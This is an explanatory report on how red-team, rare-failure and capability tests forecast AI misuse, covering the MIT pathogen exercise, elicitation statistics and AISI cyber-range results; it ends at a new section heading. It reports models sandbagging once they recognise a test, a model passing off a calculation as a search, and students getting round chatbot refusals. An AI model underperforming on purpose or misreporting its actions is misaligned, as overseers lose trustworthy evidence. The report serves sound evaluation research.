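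These results weaken any argument that a model is safe because it lacks a harmful capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) allows such "inability arguments", but only if testers have sufficiently elicited the model's capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

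One reply is to add a safety margin. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that developers should treat misuse as plausible if a model cannot do a harmful task but comes close enough that further training, better tools or better prompts could enable it to. Past gains from such improvements indicate how wide the margin should be. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research suggesting that these gains can be comparable to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

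The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, calls for safety margins in case testers fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, those capabilities later improve, or people get around the safeguards. It also requires testers to be as good at drawing out capabilities as the relevant misusers. This requirement is hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on it because the developer listed sensible methods but offered no evidence that they matched what attackers would do.

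Nobody has a good rule for how wide the margin should be. AISI estimated that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours, with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models might already be too narrow. But a very wide margin would restrict many models that could never have done the harm. A margin also only makes sense where testers can measure how close the model came to the danger level, as with a score of 45 against a level of 50. When a model refuses, there is no obvious way to measure how close it came to answering.

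### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff usually know best how to get results from its model, and they can work with versions that outsiders never see. But they may know little about a crime such as bank fraud, and they may share their colleagues' assumptions. Goldstein and Sastry add that employees who believe the company wants to release a product have reason to play down risks or avoid looking for new ones. A clean result from an in-house team is therefore weaker evidence than the team's technical skill would suggest, while an alarming result is more persuasive because the company had reasons not to want it.

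Outside contractors bring wider expertise and are less influenced by the company's habits. They can also raise the alarm if the company releases a model too early, unless a non-disclosure agreement stops them. Even without an agreement, a contractor who hopes for more work may hesitate. Goldstein and Sastry suggest paying bounties for the most serious discoveries, which would encourage contractors to search harder, but probably also to present every finding as serious.

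In the third arrangement, an independent body such as a government institute oversees the work. It can set common rules for access and confidentiality, make sure important findings become public, and vet each tester once so that every company doesn't have to. It needs enough money and staff to keep up, and it still depends on the developer for access. It might also lean towards caution, because the public would blame it more readily for a danger it missed than for a delay that proved unnecessary.

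The European code is an attempt to combine these arrangements. Signatories must use qualified external evaluators as well as their own teams, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable. Under the code, evaluators should have adequate access, including to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the external evaluators' prompts and results without permission. This protects the evaluators' independence and makes it harder for signatories to prepare their models for the evaluators' particular questions.

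### The MIT classroom exercise

A 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which students obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, shows how much red-team findings depend on the exercise's design. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise. Non-scientist students and instructors worked in three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour and one computer to question several chatbots, including GPT-4, about how someone might cause a pandemic. The students could also use search engines on their own devices. The article was based on what the groups reported at the end.

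The chatbots named four pathogens, two of them to all three groups and each of the others to only one group. They also pointed to published laboratory methods and gave advice on obtaining materials. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked out the same pathogens and methods, although the chatbots left out one serious obstacle. Two groups met occasional refusals, which they got around with techniques that anyone could find online, and the third group met none.

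This design supports the claims that chatbots available in 2023 could give people without scientific training largely accurate information about dangerous pathogens within an hour, and that the chatbots' safeguards often failed to prevent this. Neither claim needs a comparison group, because neither is about what the students could have learned elsewhere.

The article went further and concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once researchers credibly identify such agents. That conclusion depends heavily on what the chatbots added, but every group used one. If three more groups had spent an hour using only search engines and found the same four names, the transcripts would have been just as alarming, but the case for blaming the chatbots would have been much weaker. Even with those groups, the exercise would have been too small to detect anything but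 a very large difference, which is why later researchers ran larger trials with a control group.

The participants were also unusual novices. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they probably knew better than most people what to ask. The exercise covered only information, and nobody tried to make anything. According to the article, chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic.

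Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise without replicated prompts or detailed records, and published it because they found the results concerning enough to act on. Some of their proposals don't depend on the missing comparison between chatbots and other sources of information. Screening all orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would guard against a malicious customer whether they had learned from a chatbot or a library. Their proposal to remove certain research from models' training data depends on that comparison much more, because removing it would do little good if a search engine supplied the same material.

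### Recurring failures and single transcripts

Red teams find some kinds of failure repeatedly. Models accept claims of good intentions that they cannot check, as the MIT students found. They may also answer a request they refused a moment earlier, or refuse to discuss a notorious subject when it is named but answer a vaguer request in the same area.

A safeguard failure that recurs in testing is usually better evidence about future misuse than one striking transcript, which may be the luckiest result of hundreds of attempts. If different testers keep finding the same weakness, an ordinary criminal will probably find it too. Repeated findings therefore raise the estimated chance that someone gets past the safeguards, and may mean that a wider range of people could do so.

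The findings have to be reasonably independent, however. Wan and colleagues found that 53 of their 76 papers reused an existing list of risks, and many relied on the same graders. If ten papers report the same weakness using the same prompts and the same grader, they may amount to little more than one finding. The agreement between the MIT groups is likewise only modest support, because the students shared a course and a set of chatbots. A result is more reliable if it holds when the method changes. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, an attack that altered the model's internal workings had a far higher measured success rate than one that added text to the prompt with all eight graders, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the grader.

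A weakness that recurs across models is less useful for predicting which model criminals will choose, because finding it in Model M does little to distinguish Model M from the others. It does suggest that switching models would not solve the problem.

One transcript can matter more than any pattern when a single answer would be enough to cause serious harm. One complete and correct set of instructions for a weapon is more worrying than a hundred mildly rude replies. Such a transcript should be treated as strong evidence only after a specialist confirms that the instructions would work and were not already easy to find.

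## From failures in testing to failures in use

Suppose testers ask Model M 900 times for a letter in a bank's name, and it refuses every time. After release, people make the same request 90,000 times. Despite the perfect test results, the model could still comply with many of those requests, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many.

If a model is tested in n independent trials and never fails, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n and smaller when p is higher. After 900 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.33%. A failure rate at that limit would mean 300 failures in 90,000 uses.

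The limit is not an estimate, and the true rate may be far below it. Even so, a very low rate can matter at scale:

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 900 tests | Chance of at least one in 90,000 uses | Average number in 90,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.6% | 99.99% | 9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 59% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 8.6% | 0.09 |

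Testers would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, but it would probably happen after release, even if neither the model nor its users changed.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is when people treat the upper limit as the rate. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a language model, thoroughness depends partly on the grader and partly on the prompts, since 900 tests made up of nine prompts repeated 100 times provide little evidence about a tenth prompt.

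Lowering the limit by testing alone takes many tests. A limit of one in a million requires three million tests without a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a small model that sometimes wrote insecure code, and a version trained not to. Two thousand tests of each typically found no failures, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. Measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand tests.

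### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

One prompt may get a harmful answer from a model once in 1,000 tries and another once in a billion, but a tester who tries each once will probably record two refusals. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.

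They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Anthropic's Claude without safety training write 100,000 prompts about each. Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence of harmful information, or a key word from it. This calculation takes a single pass through the model.

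The next step was to forecast the riskiest prompt in a large set from a small one. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that high scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for large ψ:

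log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the small set. They then extended it to the score that only one prompt in, say, 90,000 would exceed, and converted that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 460 for 100,000. Testers who stopped at 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen only refusals, but a patient attacker with 100,000 could find one likely enough to work that it would be worth trying repeatedly.

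When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% did. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

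Accuracy to within a factor of ten is enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but not to tell a developer whether the risk is 1% or 5%. The set sentence is also a narrow target, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained the key word. In 75% of the cases where no test prompt worked more than half the time but some prompt in the larger set did, the method predicted that one would.

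Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to estimating how cold a lake is at depth from temperatures measured near the surface. The comparison also suggests how the method could fail, because in summer many lakes have a warm upper layer and then a sudden drop in temperature that shallow readings would miss. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular chatbot may receive billions of prompts a day.

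### Measuring rare answers with an altered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer, so they did not need to choose a particular sentence in advance. They first sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small models 10,000 times each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model gave its likeliest reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
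|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages in the right-hand column are probably somewhat too high. An automated grader labelled the answers, and if it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "harmful" answer even if the model had never given one. The large differences between models suggest that grader errors don't explain the whole result, but they make the exact percentages hard to trust.

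To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They weakened the internal activity that leads a model to refuse, collected answers from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated rate = average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (probability of that answer from the original model ÷ its probability from the altered model)

Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those harmful answers. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is then one in 10,000. The researchers matched their brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

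The correction works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found that on some coding tasks it rarely did. One importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and another was 11 times too high because a single rare answer dominated the average. Their own method measures how quickly failures decline as the alteration weakens, then extends that trend back to the original model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, although one was about eight times too low. All the tests involved insecure code from one small model, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for requests about weapons or fraud.

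Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not the altered one. They repeatedly shift sampling towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in the rare failure.

These methods can reveal differences between models that ordinary scores don't show. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

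### Reworded and unseen prompts

An accurate rate of harmful answers for one prompt may not help predict the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original versions and to 61% of the rewordings that the researchers had identified as riskiest.

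The researchers also tried to predict the risk from prompts they had not yet tested. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose elicitation probability is no higher than some threshold τ, then:

chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of tested prompts exceed the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Predictions from 30% of the rewordings closely matched the results for the other 70%. However, the researchers divided the rewordings at random, so the "unseen" prompts were mostly new versions of requests they had already tested. The formula also gives a chance of zero whenever no tested prompt exceeds the threshold, however many new prompts there are. The line that Jones and colleagues fitted can be used to forecast a prompt worse than any in the test set, but this requires a stronger assumption.

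Every failure rate measured in testing depends on where the prompts came from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 models produced needlessly long answers, and the estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently. They present their figures as a common basis for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

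### Forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of models' misbehaviour with their behaviour after release. They removed the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write another. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and used the resulting rates as forecasts. After the new model's release, they applied the same graders to its conversations with users. The study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations.

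Models can pass a test for extremist content and still produce it in use. OpenAI also tests its models on prompts that provoked bad behaviour in the past, and all four models scored 0.0% on extremism, which covers praise, propaganda, recruitment and assistance for extremist causes. In real use, they produced such content at rates of 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The simulation had forecast 1.3 for the model that reached 4.6, which was too low but closer than zero.

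According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast from simulated deployment was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the older tests did so in 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, but it concerned a malfunction rather than misuse: the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

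Overall, the simulation was no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, which are the ones where a developer most needs a forecast.

The simulation has an advantage partly because models can often recognise conventional tests and may behave better in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every conventional set as tests, but only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

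For misuse, the choice of conversations is a more serious limitation. The study excluded business accounts, software that connects directly to the models, temporary chats, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful fraud group could easily fall into one of these categories. OpenAI also states that the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

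### Adversaries who learn

The 59% chance in the first table assumes that every use is an independent draw from the same source as the tests. A fraudster who gets a refusal will reword the request, and will reuse or share any wording that works. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets Model M to write a letter 20% of the time and the others never work. Randomly chosen wordings would succeed once in 5,000 tries, so 1,000 uses would produce 0.2 letters on average. If 100 fraudsters learn the successful wording and each use it ten times, those 1,000 uses would produce 200 letters on average.

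Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study attackers who adapt. Their approach still supports a forecast that somebody will eventually get a harmful answer, since attackers who adapt should get one sooner than random prompts would. A forecast that such answers will stay rare is much less reliable. It could still hold if the company notices and blocks the successful wording, but that depends on monitoring, which none of these methods measures.

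Ordinary changes in what people ask seem to matter less, at least over a few months. Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, changes in users' conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. Forecasts for fairly common outputs can therefore be useful when a new model resembles the last one and serves similar people. The researchers warn against assuming the same after a sudden change in a model's capabilities, which is also when new kinds of misuse seem most likely.

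### From harmful outputs to harm

All these studies count outputs, but an output is only one step towards harm. Suppose Model M writes 300 convincing letters in a bank's name. Perhaps 200 go to students, journalists and the bank's own fraud trainers. Of the 100 that go to fraudsters, 90 may replace templates that worked just as well, and mail filters may stop nine of the other ten. The output rate would be the same if all 300 had gone to fraudsters who had no other way to write them.

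Comparing two models by their output rates can also mislead. If a new safeguard stops 290 of the 300 letters but the remaining ten go to the most persistent fraud groups, outputs have fallen by 97% but losses may hardly have changed. One letter can do a lot of damage, because a fraudster can send it to 100,000 customers without asking the model again.

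## Tests of what models can do

Capability tests measure how good a model is at a task. A count of harmful outputs does not, so a letter from Model M counts the same whether it would fool a bank's own staff or nobody. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes capability tests as the dominant way of judging how likely and how severe misuse would be. Testers can't carry out the harmful task itself, so they infer a model's ability from something safer.

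### From a harmful task to a score

Suppose the developer wants to know whether Model M could run a bank fraud from start to finish. Testers divide the fraud into skills: finding customers' details, writing to them, answering their doubts and moving the money. For each skill they choose a proxy, a harmless task that stands in for the harmful one. To test the writing, they have both Model M and fraud investigators write letters from a fictional bank, then ask volunteers which ones they would trust. The investigators' letters provide a human baseline. The volunteers trust 40% of the model's letters and 35% of the investigators'. The developer had decided in advance that matching the investigators would count as dangerous, so Model M has crossed the threshold.

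Every step in this procedure rests on an assumption. Dividing the fraud into skills works only if the list is complete and a model with all of the skills could combine them. If most frauds fail at moving the money, and the testers had no proxy for that step, a high score on the other skills would mean little. The proxy is valid only if volunteers behave like customers, although they know they are in a study and have no money at stake. The baseline depends on investigators writing as well as fraudsters. The threshold depends on the danger starting near expert level, but someone who can send a million letters might profit from much worse ones.

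Published test questions may also have been in a model's training data, which would raise the model's score without making it more capable. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the original wording of 19 public benchmarks out of its safety ratings and uses reworded questions and simulated work settings instead. Its ratings of 18 models fell by 14 to 37 points when they were based on each model's worst answer to a question instead of its average answer.

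Their dashboard also combines safety and capability in one rating:

rating = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score, c is its general capability, and w is the weight that the user gives to capability. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, while model B has 60 and 20 (both models are invented). A is rated safer when w is 0, by 80 to 60, but B is rated safer when w is 0.5, by 69 to 57. Users cannot find the right value of w by testing, because it is a judgement about how far capability alone makes a model dangerous. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 people who had tried the dashboard, only 10 reported understanding what a score does not represent.

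### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological proxy is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced it in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

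Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

The scoring rule makes both figures lower, and the gap between them wider, than scoring each statement separately would. Suppose every question had five statements and a virologist judged each one correctly 74% of the time. The chance of getting all five right would be 0.74⁵, or 22%. A model that judged 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. So a score twice the experts' could reflect a fairly modest advantage on each statement. The strict rule still has some justification, because a laboratory worker who gets one of five things wrong may ruin the experiment.

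By November 2026, it was no longer unusual for a model to beat the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places Beam, a newly developed language model, among the highest scorers. The report covers only the 107 questions that don't need images, out of 279 in its version of the test. Experts averaged 21.1% on those 107. Beam's result is therefore not directly comparable with o3's, which came from the earlier, larger set.

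The report describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. In each question, an expert has already noticed that the experiment failed and chosen which details to include. A novice at a bench may not realise that anything is wrong, or may describe the wrong symptom. Misuse also requires obtaining materials, handling them competently, and continuing through weeks of failed attempts. A second test in the same report, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Its subject is closer to the feared harm, but it is still a test of knowledge.

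### RAND and the sceptics

Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger because assessors wrongly assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. They point to people who managed complex technical work without formal expertise, such as the Norwegian terrorist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also list elements of a successful weapons project that a model could explain in writing. By their assessment, three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through the laboratory recovery of a live virus. They fault existing benchmarks for overlooking how models help both novices and people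 who already have some skill.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had been more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found the existing studies speculative or methodologically immature, and concluded that the available evidence did not point to an immediate risk from the models of the time.

The main question is whether accurate written guidance is enough to get the work done. The Norwegian case shows that it can be, at least for explosives. A forecaster would also want to know how many people tried something similar and failed, but nobody knows. The virus demonstration is evidence that the models' text was accurate, but it does not show whether a novice could have followed that text, or could have managed with published papers instead. The MIT classroom exercise also lacked that comparison with published papers.

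The sceptical argument also has a gap, because weak studies make the size of the risk uncertain but don't show that it is small. The models that Peppin and colleagues had in mind also came before o3's result. An even higher score on the virology test would do little to settle the dispute, since both sides could accept it and still disagree about the bench work, which a laboratory trial with novices would test directly.

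### Simulated networks

In computer security, testers can get much closer to the harmful task, because they can build a network for the model to attack, which AISI calls a cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. A range also tests whether a model can combine the skills that shorter exercises test one at a time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at the expert-level short exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

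In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI didn't take this as proof that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers in the same network.

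A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three successes, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time by chance. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reported that no model had solved it before.

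Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. They contained weaknesses that AISI had planted, they had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this time the builders planted no route in. The model had to find one. AISI tested three OpenAI models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical times and costs:

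| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault. Headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

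Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model can break into this network. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 22%, using the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. For estimating what share of real companies the model could break into, however, the sample size is one, because every run attacked the same network.

The test conditions also differed from a real attack, some in the model's favour and some against it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and Zorz describe most of them:

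| Condition | Likely effect on an estimate of real attacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Too high for users of the public version, but not for anyone who gets past the safeguards |
| Automated protection, but no security staff watching or responding | Too high for companies that have such staff |
| A set-up error gave the models extra access at the start | Too high for an outsider, but closer for an attacker who is already inside |
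| No internet access | Too low |
| No person to steer the model when it got stuck | Too low for a skilled attacker |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' abilities on this range, where better tools or bigger budgets could only help. The description doesn't apply to a company with security staff on duty overnight, because avoiding them is a different task that nobody measured.

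The last step is to compare the result with a threshold. One of the two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in OpenAI's safety framework is to devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level, and AISI judged that its results supported the rating. The test fit the definition quite closely, since the models received only an objective and did original security research to reach it. Applying the threshold still required a judgment that one simulated network without defenders was hardened enough.

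### Zeros and perfect scores

Zero Energy was meant to stay difficult for some time, and the first models to solve it did so in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, had never succeeded. Part of the explanation may lie in how long tasks work. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one with the same independent probability, its chance of finishing is that probability multiplied by itself 32 times:

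| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A model at 80% would almost certainly score zero in ten attempts. Two or three rounds of ordinary improvement could take its successor past 50%. Real attacks don't follow this pattern exactly, since a model can retry a failed step or find a way round it. Still, a score of zero on a long task can hide a lot of progress. The average number of steps completed is a better guide to future performance, so AISI's figure of 16 steps for the second-best model in April was informative even though that model never finished.

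Low scores also become outdated because testers can later get better results from the same model. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Reports of negative results should therefore include the test date, the time and token limits, and a description of the tools. Any decision that relies on a negative result needs a date for retesting.

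Once all models do well on a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, and testers call it saturated. If one model truly solves 98% of a set of tasks and another 99.5%, the first fails four times as often, but a 200-task test would typically show a difference of only three tasks, which could easily be luck or marking errors. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be unable to separate the most capable models, which was one reason for building Zero Energy.

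Harder tasks can again reveal differences between models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tasks. The largest improvement was on FrontierCyber, which uses real systems and groups them by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Time and cost can also distinguish models that always succeed. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had perfect scores, but the newer model cost about 60% less per success.

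A test can also stop being useful for forecasting before any model scores 100%. When o3 overtook the virologists in 2025, that distinguished it from most other models. If nearly every leading model now does the same, the likelihood ratio of "beats the experts" is close to 1, and the result doesn't help predict which of them is most likely to be misused. Saturation also makes it harder to show that a model is safe. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

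### When a model recognises the test

These tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, as OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-5.2, and a model can score below its ability. It might do so because its training rewarded caution in situations that look like tests, or because a high score would lead to restrictions. The second case would be a malfunction rather than misuse, but it would still make the test unreliable as evidence about misuse, since a criminal might later gain access to the model's full ability.

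The possibility that a model holds back during tests weakens only reassuring results, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. In the earlier example, the chance that Model M has a dangerous ability fell from 20% to 2.4% when skilled testers found nothing. If a capable model would hold back in 30% of tests, the testers' detection rate drops from 90% to 63%, and the chance falls only to 8.5%. The 30% is invented, and no developer can reliably measure the true figure for a new model.

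Testers can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming. They can train it directly on the task, make the test resemble ordinary work, or check whether it does unusually badly on dangerous subjects compared with harmless ones of similar difficulty. These methods can fail, so a low score is still suspect if the model does well on all closely related tasks.

### What a particular actor gains

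The Zero Energy models worked alone, but misuse involves a person. Zhang argues that developers usually leave that person implicit, and proposes that they describe the threat actor before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Zhang's profile has six attributes. Here they are for two invented attackers:

| Attribute | Lone teenager | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
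| Technical sophistication | Runs tools that other people wrote | Adapts tools and writes new ones |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has never seen a company network | Has broken into several |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Has ten people with separate roles |
| Operational infrastructure | A home computer | Rented servers and stolen logins |
| Financial capacity | $500 | $500,000 |
| Time horizon | A weekend | Six months |

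GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit either attacker's budget and schedule. For the teenager, the result overstates the gain from the public version, because the model would refuse some requests and the teenager has no foothold inside the company. The group may have solved both problems before it starts, and its members could step in when the model gets stuck. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the group might achieve more than the test suggests. Some of that achievement might not be due to the model, however. If the group's members could already break into such a network, the model would not give them a new ability, but it would save them time and let them attack more companies.

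Profiles matter most for models with published weights, which developers can't withdraw. Anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards, so a realistic test leaves them off. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests, in which its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

The attributes used to profile attackers may need revising. Drawing on a year of Anthropic's investigations into real attackers, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* whether an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous the attacker is. If a model supplies the sophistication, a profile that ranks a teenager as harmless for lack of skill could be wrong, and money, patience and a way to profit from a break-in may matter more.

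We cannot tell from a profile of an actor whether that actor exists or will act. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster based on those scores. It is much weaker evidence against a prediction of more frequent attacks over a year or two, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards, criminals take time to change their methods, and victims may not know which tools the attackers used.

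## Trials that compare people with and without a model

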